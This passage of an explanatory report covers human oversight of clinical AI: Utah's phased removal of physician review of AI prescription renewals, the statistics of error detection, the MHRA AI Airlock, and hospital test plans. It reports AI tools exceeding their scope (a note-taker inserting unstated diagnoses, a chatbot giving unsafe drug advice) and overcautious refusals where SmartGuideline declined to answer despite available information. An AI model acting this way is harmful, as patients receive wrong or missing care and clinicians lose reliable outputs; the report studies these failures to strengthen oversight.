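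H usually matters most because its plausible range is wide. Changing s from 0.83 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 1.2% to 2%, while changing H from 100 to 1,000 moves it from 1.2% to 0.12%. If a review takes three minutes, setting H to 100 equates the harm with five hours of staff time. That may be about right for a delayed repeat prescription, but it seems far too low for the seizure caused by 40 units of insulin.

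No experiment can determine the right value for a health outcome. The APLUS tutorial rates a healthy person's life at 1.0, or 0.7 after unnecessary surgery. Necessary surgery raises the rating for severe artery disease from 0.60 to 0.68. With these ratings, one unnecessary operation cancels the benefit of nearly four necessary ones. The designers took the ratings from clinicians and published estimates, but a patient who fears losing a leg might rate these outcomes differently.

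The developer should not set H, because a low value means fewer reviews and makes the product look more efficient. Hospital managers also have a reason to prefer a low value, since fewer reviews save staff time. It would be better for clinicians and patients to propose a value for each kind of harm, and for a named senior person, such as the medical director, to approve it and record the reasons. A useful safeguard from the Ehlers-Danlos protocol is to report results for a range of values, which shows how much they depend on the choice.

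The person who approves the threshold must be accountable for it, because a reviewer can't be accountable for outputs they never see. If an output with a 1.1% risk falls below the threshold and harms a patient, only the person who approved the threshold can explain why no clinician saw it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends settling who is accountable for a tool's failures before deployment. Utah faces the same question with real patients as it phases out physician review of AI prescription renewals.

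A hospital's review threshold implies a value for H, even if the hospital never discusses it. If the hospital reviews only outputs with an error risk above 5%, and its reviewers catch 83% of errors, it is treating the harm as equal to about 24 reviews, or 72 minutes of staff time. Few medical directors would accept that figure for a seizure. If the real reason for the 5% threshold is a shortage of reviewers, the person who sets the staffing budget should be accountable for it.

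## Utah's prescription renewals: removing physician review in stages

In Utah, software from the company Doctronic questions patients online and recommends whether to renew their prescriptions. Unlike a simulation, this supervised live test involves real patients and no planted errors. A physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. A live test has to follow any simulation, because only real use shows how often the software errs with the patients who use it and what happens to them afterwards.

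Utah plans to remove physician review in stages. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, but those physicians worked for Doctronic. Physician review can be relaxed after 250 renewals in a group of drugs, which is too few to rule out a serious error in one of every hundred renewals.

### A renewal, from login to pharmacy

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic all signed it in October 2025. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and lets it suspend state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI.

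Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She creates an account, and an outside service verifies her identity. She photographs the label on her pill bottle, and the software identifies the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches hers. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

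The patient then answers the software's questions about why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what allergies she has, what other medicines she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the appropriate laboratory tests. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. She can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal back to one. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

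Most of the evidence from before the launch concerned care other than prescription renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the evidence limited.

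### Three phases and a changing count

| Phase | Physician review in the signed agreement | What the review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before the pharmacy receives it | The unsafe renewal itself |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Further doses, if the physician acts quickly |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals | Mainly the same error in later patients |

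News reports in January 2026 said that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, but the agreement counted 250 patients across all drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ). Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to phase two.

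This improves on the original rule, under which advance review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, most of whom wanted cholesterol tablets. The FAQ does not define the groups, but the agreement sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum standards. A related pilot by Legion Health does have minimum standards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's published agreement rate of 91% would fall below the 98% threshold, though the two pilots may define agreement differently.

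### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

Out of every 100 requests, that gives roughly these numbers:

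| | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI escalated | 9 | 19 |

The physician therefore thought about 25 requests needed a closer look, and the AI recommended renewal for six of them, about a quarter. The 91% figure makes the software look better at spotting problems than it was, because most requests were routine.

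The disagreements were fairly mild, with the physicians typically wanting something like a laboratory result before renewing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician then reviewed these cases and usually considered the extra information unnecessary. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved. However, the second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. Also rechecking some of the 66 approved renewals would have shown how often a second physician finds a problem the first missed.

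The reviewers also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing a symptom it had failed to draw out. Because nobody planted errors, the results don't show how often reviewers would stop one. High agreement could mean that the software is good, or that the reviewers approve too readily, as the MedStar doctors did with their draft replies. The published percentages come from a small sample, and the reviewers' employer wants the pilot to succeed.

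According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

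The state has begun an independent review. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah promises third-party validation of the reported data, but the FAQ gives no result, though it already covers pilots approved in October 2026. The Doctronic pilot's first term ended that month, and the FAQ says the office decides whether to continue it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme. The pilot has probably continued, but its formal status in December 2026 is unclear, as is whether any drug group has left phase one.

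### What 250 clean renewals prove

If physicians review 250 renewals in one group and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If each renewal independently has a chance p of containing a serious error, the chance that none of the 250 contains one is (1 − p)^250. That chance is 29% if the error rate is 0.5%, and 8% if the rate is 1%.

Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

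(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%.

So 250 clean renewals are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2%, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases. Ruling out rarer errors takes many more cases:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean renewals needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

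A single serious error among the 250 would raise the limit from 1.2% to 1.9%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share s, the limit becomes 1.2% divided by s. At the 83% stop rate from the Imperial simulation, the limit is 1.4%. If Doctronic's reviewers caught only a third of errors, roughly as the MedStar doctors did, it would be 3.6%. A review of the paperwork would also miss harm that appears weeks later, such as a bleed.

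Finding no errors in a group's 250 renewals is only weak evidence about the rarer drugs in that group. The agreement's class for inflammation and pain includes cetirizine, a common hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and thin the bones. If only ten of the 250 renewals were for prednisone, those ten alone would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26% for that drug.

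The count should also restart when the company changes the software in a way that could affect its decisions. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. The earlier version's clean record would not show that a version that escalates less is safe. The office says it is in no hurry for the software to become less cautious.

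In phase three, the audits would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error and physicians reviewed a random 10%, it would take about 30,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of sampling even one error. By then, about 30 patients would have received a renewal with a serious error. With a 5% sample, the figures would be about 60,000 renewals and 60 patients. Auditors could find errors sooner by choosing the riskiest renewals, as with the escalation threshold.

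Simulation can help with rare errors because researchers can make the dangerous situation common. They could give the software 250 invented patients who take the blood thinner apixaban and mention a sign of bleeding. If it escalated all 250, its miss rate for such patients would be below about 1.2%. If one real request in 100 came from such a patient, fewer than about 1.2 requests in 10,000 would have this error. A live test would need roughly 25,000 renewals without this error to show the same thing. The simulated result applies to real patients only if the invented ones describe their symptoms as vaguely and incompletely as real ones do, which the live test would have to check.

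### Is a prescription record enough?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the division that licenses physicians, learned of the pilot only after its launch, although Doctronic's proposal had promised to share results with the board. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

Its medical argument is that a renewal is a clinical decision, even if it looks like paperwork. The physician can adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then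 has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

Some patients have problems they don't know about. If the woman taking lisinopril has early kidney failure, she may feel well and answer every question truthfully without revealing it. A blood test in her doctor's records might show the problem, but Surescripts would show only that she has been collecting her tablets.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was checking every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. This is a good answer about phase one, but the board's objection applies mostly to the later phases, in which a physician checks renewals afterwards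 or not at all.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied more fully on 6 May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office concedes that full health records can reveal falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, or a doctor's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the prescription data. It also accepts that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

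But the office argues that many ordinary renewals happen without this information. In busy practices, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. Requiring full records would also exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may go without medicine if the pilot can't renew their prescriptions using incomplete records.

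The office considered three options: requiring access to records or a free telehealth appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of these, or changing nothing. It chose the second, under which Doctronic would have to make the offer by the patient's second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. The office proposed further requirements for higher-risk drugs. Patients taking apixaban, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, have current laboratory results on file, and see a physician after about 90 days.

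The office bases this choice partly on the doubtful claim that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which full records would matter most. The same memo gives metformin and statins, which are both on the list, as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are relevant. Its extra rules for apixaban also imply that laboratory results matter for some drugs on the list. An emergency refill is a weak precedent too, because it covers a gap, whereas the AI can renew a prescription for 90 days more than once.

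The board compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient, while the office compares it with a rushed approval or a missed prescription. Either could be right for a particular patient, and the pilot has no comparison group to show which is more common. An inexpensive test during phase one could settle part of the dispute. For patients who agree to share their records, a physician could decide on the renewal using only the AI's information, then open the full record and decide again. If hardly any decisions changed, the office's choice would look sound. If many changed for one drug, renewals of that drug should require a record.

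Relations between the state and the board have improved since April. They set up a joint working group, and the office removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews in the newer acne pilot.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

Suppose the pilot reaches phase three and the software renews apixaban for a patient who should have stopped taking it. The prescription carries the name of a physician who never saw it, and the patient has a serious bleed.

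Under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against clinicians whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or another clinician. It also won't treat the software's authorised renewals as unlawful conduct while Doctronic keeps to the terms. The protection for clinicians probably doesn't cover a careless review in phase one, because a physician who reviews a renewal is more than the named prescriber.

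The FAQ says that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", which seems inconsistent with a promise not to enforce them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the newer pilots also receive relief from enforcement.

Patients can still sue. The agreement preserves every legal remedy against Doctronic and makes the company cover claims against the two state offices. But Doctronic's terms of service said that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient had more than 50 renewals in six months. The May memo proposed removing these terms for the renewal service. The state's slides list an update to clarify liability, and the FAQ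 now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

Insurance can ensure there is money to pay a claim. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. According to the FAQ, companies in the pilots must either carry insurance for AI-related harm or self-insure, although the signed agreement does not list this among Doctronic's obligations. Self-insurance depends on the company's finances, and a policy pays only within its limits and exclusions. Insurance also does not give the patient an explanation, and a judge does not have to apply the standard an insurer chooses.

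The law on how a court would divide the liability is unsettled. The patient could argue that Doctronic practised medicine negligently, that it sold a defective product, or that the named physician owed him a duty of care. The physician could reply that she never met him and had no chance to stop the renewal. If the court still held her liable, she would be an almost pure liability sink, protected from her regulator but not from the patient's lawsuit. The company and the state chose to end the physician's check, so they should have to answer for the error, as should those who set a hospital's review threshold.

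Federal law adds another uncertainty. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A system that renews prescriptions seems to fall under both. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force.

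In January, the FDA declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview. Its former chief counsel Lowell Schiller suggested that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation. The FDA's inaction therefore does not mean it has found the software safe, and the agency could change its position while patients are using the service.

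## The UK regulator's AI Airlock and tabletop exercises

Regulators can also look for gaps in responsibility by discussing a problem before anything goes wrong. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, does this in what it calls "simulation workshops". Officials, clinicians, companies and patient representatives discuss a regulatory problem raised by particular AI products. They do not treat real or simulated patients.

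The workshops assigned most duties after a product's launch to the manufacturer, but left unclear who must keep a hospital service running if the hospital has to stop using the AI. A hospital can look for similar gaps in its own arrangements with a tabletop exercise, a one-hour discussion.

### Workshops and product tests

The workshops belong to the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and regulators try out products, and the rules for them, under controlled conditions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three "environments":

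- simulation, the roundtable workshop;
- virtual, where the product runs on controlled data to answer a specific question;
- real-world, where the product runs in the setting it was made for, but separately from patients' care and from decisions about it.

Only the virtual and real-world environments test the product itself. Real-world testing here is close to shadow running, and the MHRA does not count it as a clinical investigation.

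The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four products. One, SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions using national guidelines. Health Tech World's *MHRA opens second round of AI testing scheme* (2025) describes two others, one for planning cancer treatment and one for monitoring how well AI performs in clinical use. Phase 2 began in April 2025 and took seven products from 51 applications.

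| Product | What it does | Question for the regulator | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | When does note-taking become decision support? | All three |
| Nu and Aegis | Coach and monitor people losing weight | When does wellness advice become medical? | Workshop only |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises patients' records | How should the maker monitor and update it? | All three |
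| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye disease | How can anyone monitor it with so few patients? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? | Workshop only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit it? | All three |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should the maker validate and retrain it? | Workshop only |

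### A note-taker that starts to diagnose

TORTUS is an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The clinician must review each draft before it enters the patient's record. The company wrote its own account of the tests for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

A medical device's intended purpose, the manufacturer's official statement of what the device is for, determines its risk class. TORTUS's intended purpose is to produce documentation, and the statement rules out replacing a professional's decisions about diagnosis or treatment. On that basis, the company had certified the product as Class I, the lowest class, without a check by an outside body.

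Language models sometimes add things to consultation notes that nobody said. Suppose a patient complains of tiredness, and the draft note adds "probable iron deficiency", which neither she nor the doctor mentioned. The software has suggested a diagnosis, even if that wasn't its intended purpose. TORTUS calls this scope drift. The company divided notes into short chunks and looked for any that had no support in the consultation and could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision.

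It tested two safety mechanisms. The Shell compares each chunk with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The Context Guardrail screens any extra text the clinician types in. For example, it should block a request to add the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan.

TORTUS first tested every on/off combination of the two mechanisms on about 490 simulated consultations, mostly from public datasets, with three kinds of typed text. It then ran the same combinations in shadow mode on real consultations, some with text typed by the clinician and some without.

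| | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks with drift, Shell off | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Chunks with drift, Shell on | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Chunks with support in the source, Shell on | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The MHRA describes the Shell as consistently effective in both settings, but on these figures it removed about 86% of the drift in simulated consultations and only 55% in real ones. If the company had stopped after the simulated consultations, it would have expected less than a quarter of the drift that remained in real ones. The Context Guardrail worked against planted requests but made no significant difference in real consultations, probably because real clinicians rarely type such requests.

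A drift rate of 1.3% sounds low, but a note has many chunks. The MHRA puts the share of real notes with possible out-of-scope content at about 39% without safeguards and 20% with them. These figures agree with the table if a note has about 17 chunks and drift strikes them independently:

1 − (1 − 0.029)^17 ≈ 39% and 1 − (1 − 0.013)^17 ≈ 20%.

So even with the safeguards on, about one note in five may need a correction from the clinician.

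With the Shell on, 1.3% of chunks in real consultations drifted and 1.1% lacked support. These figures are inconsistent, because drift is unsupported by definition and so can't be more common than unsupported text. A language model apparently rated the drift, since the appendices include a prompt for rating it, and it may have classified some chunks differently from the software that checks for support.

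The published results do not include how often clinicians corrected the faulty notes, although the arrangement depends on them doing so. Delegates who discussed TORTUS at a workshop feared a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking because the notes are usually right. The company ran the tests and analysed the results itself, and it sells the Shell as part of its product.

TORTUS has since moved up a class to UKCA Class IIa, as its partner company X-on announced in *TORTUS achieves UKCA Class IIa certification*. This certification requires an outside assessment. Clinicians must still review every output.

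### Who must detect, report and act on a fault

Participants in three workshops discussed what should happen when a product goes wrong in use. One workshop, in February 2025, covered hallucinations, and two in February 2026 covered intended purpose and surveillance after launch. The table combines their conclusions, which the MHRA publishes as summaries of discussion, not as policy or formal guidance.

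| | Manufacturer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor performance, customer reviews and signs that users are checking less | Notice when a product goes beyond its purpose | Review outputs, and notice when a product goes beyond its purpose |
| Report | Report incidents to the MHRA and tell users about important updates | No separate duty | Report problems to the MHRA |
| Act | Build in safeguards, correct the product, return to an earlier version if necessary | Keep the service running, though the split with the manufacturer is unclear | Question or override the output |

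The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in the hallucination workshop recommended automated checks alongside human ones because even experienced reviewers may miss errors.

Stricter software can fail to provide available information, as the tests of SmartGuideline showed. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o produced six in 80. But in 35 of the 333, SmartGuideline replied that it could not answer although the information was there. Clinicians can at least see such a refusal, but participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, especially if the clinician doesn't know it is missing.

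The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at the surveillance workshop attributed over-reliance to the software, the clinical environment and the pressure of work rather than to individual clinicians. They agreed that manufacturers must design products that help people review outputs properly. To detect over-reliance, a manufacturer could watch for clinicians spending less time on each summary or sending less feedback. These signals are ambiguous because clinicians may also finish sooner when the summaries have improved.

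A weakness of this division of duties is that the manufacturer can notice a problem it can't fix. It can record how long a clinician spends on a note, but if she checks less because her clinic is overbooked, only the hospital can change how many patients she sees. The MHRA directs none of the Phase 2 report's 31 recommendations specifically at hospitals or clinicians. That is understandable for a regulator of products, but a hospital can't take its own list of duties from the report.

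Reporting is also weak. Delegates at the third workshop doubted that lay users would notice a product exceeding its purpose, and suggested that the health system and outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. Clinicians can report problems with medicines and devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but many don't know that it covers AI.

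If a fault is serious, somebody has to return the product to an earlier version or switch it off. Delegates wanted manufacturers to set the conditions for this in advance. They also recognised that a hospital may struggle to cope without the AI once its staffing and routines have adapted to it. NHS clinical safety standards place strong duties on the organisation that uses the software, while the device regulations have a different emphasis, so it is uncertain who must arrange a fallback.

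Delegates disagreed most about changes to a product after approval. Some wanted the regulator involved in nearly all of them, while others thought even significant changes could go through a lighter process. They were also divided over adding new groups of patients under a plan agreed in advance, though they accepted that moving from adults to children would probably need a fresh assessment. DeepX raised the possibility of using such a plan to reduce, in stages, clinicians' confirmation of its outputs, much as Utah intends to do with prescription renewals. Delegates thought reducing oversight was more likely to count as a significant change, but did not settle how to classify it.

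At the earlier workshop, only some participants backed a proposal to sort uses of language models into no-go, caution and safe zones. Clinical notes would fall into the caution zone, where a person must supervise.

The reports mostly give no counts, so it is hard to tell how many delegates held any of these views. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated Phase 2, found strong satisfaction overall, but some participants thought the workshops were too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise.

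### The National Commission and the Airlock's third phase

The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The Airlock's findings informed the Commission's work. The Commission's call for evidence received 761 responses. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps.

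In September 2026 the Commission published 44 recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, recommendation 28 is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should clearly allocate responsibilities, including for risk controls. Such a contract could specify who arranges the fallback. Other recommendations call for clearer ways to report problems and for providers to train their staff.

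The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, in which hospitals would use a product under controlled conditions while evidence builds up (Mills & Reeve, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026). Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that regulators could gain powers to penalise developers whose products fall below the required standard.

On 6 October 2026 the government confirmed it would take forward all 44, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this does not immediately change the law. For now, a hospital that buys AI must negotiate the division of duties itself.

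The third phase of the Airlock opened for applications on the same day. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, which listed no participants in November, it will focus on surveillance after launch and oversight throughout a product's life, and academics and other developers can apply as well as device manufacturers. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) gives its funding as £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. Woodnewton's most consistent finding was that participants wanted clearer guidance from the programme, so the third phase will probably need to do more than publish further workshop reports.

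### A tabletop exercise for a hospital

Concrete scenarios changed how the Airlock's delegates judged whether a product was a medical device. When they discussed the question in the abstract, they gave weight to the product's wording and disclaimers, but once they had scenarios, they judged mainly by what the product did. A hospital that wants to know who is responsible for its AI should therefore give its staff a specific incident to work through.

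The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for facilitators, sets out a format for a tabletop exercise that suits any organisation, not just those in healthcare. Three to five people, including the facilitator, meet for an hour and see the scenario for the first time on the day. They spend ten minutes on the briefing, ten on a first discussion, thirty on "injects" (pieces of news that raise the pressure) and ten on agreeing what to do.

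The facilitator makes clear that nobody is there to take the blame, and steers the group away from discussing how the AI works. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

In one of the guide's scenarios, a chatbot saves time for a business but starts to mislead its customers. The guide advises against changing the core of a scenario, so the hospital scenario here is a new one based on the same idea and timings.

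A hospital bought a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments, and calls to the wards have fallen by a third. Patients have also begun asking it about their medicines, and it answers. It tells patients on the blood thinner apixaban to wait ten days after minor surgery before restarting the drug, instead of the two days given in the surgeons' leaflet. The longer gap could lead to a stroke.

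A ward nurse, a pharmacist, an IT manager and a deputy medical director take part with a facilitator, and have the vendor's contract in front of them. The facilitator starts by asking who decided what the chatbot may answer, and who checks that it keeps to that. If nobody checks, the hospital has no way of noticing scope drift. The facilitator then introduces the injects.

| Minute | News | Questions | Answers that expose a gap |
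|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | On Friday evening, two patients tell the nurse about the advice | Who can switch the chatbot off tonight? | "IT can." But nobody in IT is on call for it |
| 30 | The vendor says it updated the chatbot on Tuesday and emailed the hospital | Who reads these emails? Who decides whether an update needs testing? | The emails go to a project manager who left in the spring |
| 40 | Since Tuesday, 140 patients have asked about apixaban, and one has had a stroke | Who contacts the other 139? Who reports the fault to the MHRA? Who explains it to the patient's family? | The ward expects the pharmacy to call them, but the pharmacy can't see the chat records. The hospital and the vendor each assume the other has reported it |

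A duty can be unassigned even when everyone agrees on who should do it. The group agrees that IT should switch the chatbot off, but no one in IT could do so on a Friday night, so the task fails Porter and colleagues' test of fair assignment. The question about the family concerns accountability, and "the vendor" is a poor answer because the hospital chose to use the chatbot with its patients.

The guide recommends finishing with up to three problems and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically make progress on within a few months. The hospital might give the on-call site manager the authority and the means to switch the chatbot off, and have the vendor send its notices to a shared mailbox that a named person reads. The contract could also specify which side reports a fault and how quickly.

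An hour's discussion can reveal that a rota is missing or that nobody reads a mailbox, because the people in the room know this or can quickly check. It will miss gaps that the scenario doesn't cover, or that only an absent colleague knows about.

A tabletop exercise also can't show how people behave under pressure. The nurse may sincerely say that she would report the advice at once, but she is sitting down, has no patients waiting and has just heard that nobody will blame her. The Shared CAIRE clinicians, for example, sounded less comfortable disagreeing with the AI than doctors did in a survey. The two junior doctors at Imperial who gave in to a nurse might well have said in a tabletop exercise that they would stand firm.

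Some answers are easy to check afterwards. For example, if the group concludes that the site manager can switch the chatbot off within ten minutes, the hospital can ring the on-call number one Friday evening and time how long it takes to do this.

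## A worked test plan for one hospital

A tabletop exercise can show that nobody is on call to switch software off, but not whether a doctor would notice a dangerous dose. A hospital needs both kinds of evidence before it uses AI at the bedside, and it can collect both in one procedure. The hospital, staff, software and pass marks in this example are invented.

The hospital's intensive-care unit treats about ten patients with sepsis at a time, and 61 doctors prescribe there. Every four hours, the software recommends an hourly dose of fluid and noradrenaline for each patient. That makes about 60 recommendations a day, or 10,000 in about five and a half months. A doctor must accept each recommendation before a nurse changes the pump. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a similar system, Imperial's AI Clinician, which sorts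 each patient into one of 750 states and suggests doses for the next step.

### The hazards and who deals with them

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* advises manufacturers to involve clinicians in looking for hazards, because engineers and safety staff alone are unlikely to find them all. One method it lists is to apply guidewords, such as "incorrect", "late" and "omission", to the information that passes through a system. On this unit, "late" might lead a nurse to think of a dose based on an old blood pressure reading.

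Festor and colleagues set numerical limits for the four dosing hazards they defined in 2022. For example, they counted it as hazardous to give more than 0.65 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute to a patient whose mean arterial pressure was above 95 mmHg. They warn that no clear threshold exists and that some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need a high pressure. They also say a fully developed system should cover further hazards, including giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure, so the hospital adds that one.

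| Hazard | Detects | Decides | Acts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little treatment for low blood pressure | Bedside nurse | Doctor on duty | Bedside nurse | Doctor on duty |
| Too much noradrenaline | Bedside nurse | Doctor on duty | Bedside nurse | Doctor on duty |
| Too much fluid for a patient with heart failure | Doctor on duty | Consultant on call | Bedside nurse | Doctor on duty |
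| Dose based on the wrong weight | Admitting nurse | Doctor on duty | Bedside nurse | Admitting nurse |
| Software fails or repeats an unsafe error | Nurse in charge | Consultant on call | Site manager, who switches it off | Clinical safety officer |

Staff should check that each person can do their assigned task. If the hospital had relied on the pharmacist's daily visit to detect wrong weights, up to six recommendations could have used a wrong weight before anyone checked.

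The software also needs owners. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends two, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology, even if a vendor supplies the tool. A separate team should oversee the owners and, if possible, include neither of them.

### Seeded errors, obvious and plausible

| Hazard | Obvious error | Plausible error |
|---|---|---|
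| Too little treatment | No noradrenaline and almost no fluid at a pressure of 50 | No change at a pressure of 66, for a patient who normally has high blood pressure and has almost stopped passing urine |
| Too much noradrenaline | Maximum dose at a pressure of 100 | Double the dose because the arterial line reads 52, although its sensor is too high and the arm cuff reads 74 |
| Too much fluid | 250 ml an hour for a patient who has accumulated 12 litres | 120 ml an hour for a patient whose heart failure appears only in yesterday's scan report |
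| Wrong weight | A 70 kg patient recorded as 7 kg, which cuts the noradrenaline dose to a tenth | A 70 kg patient recorded as 110 kg at an earlier admission, which makes the dose 57% too high |

The obvious errors resemble those at Imperial. A doctor can catch the plausible errors only by using information that the software lacks or has misread.

Plausible errors are harder to label. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the traditional target in sepsis as a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but adds that a single target no longer seems appropriate. So the hospital asks five intensive-care doctors from elsewhere to label every recommendation independently, and drops any they disagree on. This makes the test fairer but easier than real practice, because it removes the most ambiguous cases.

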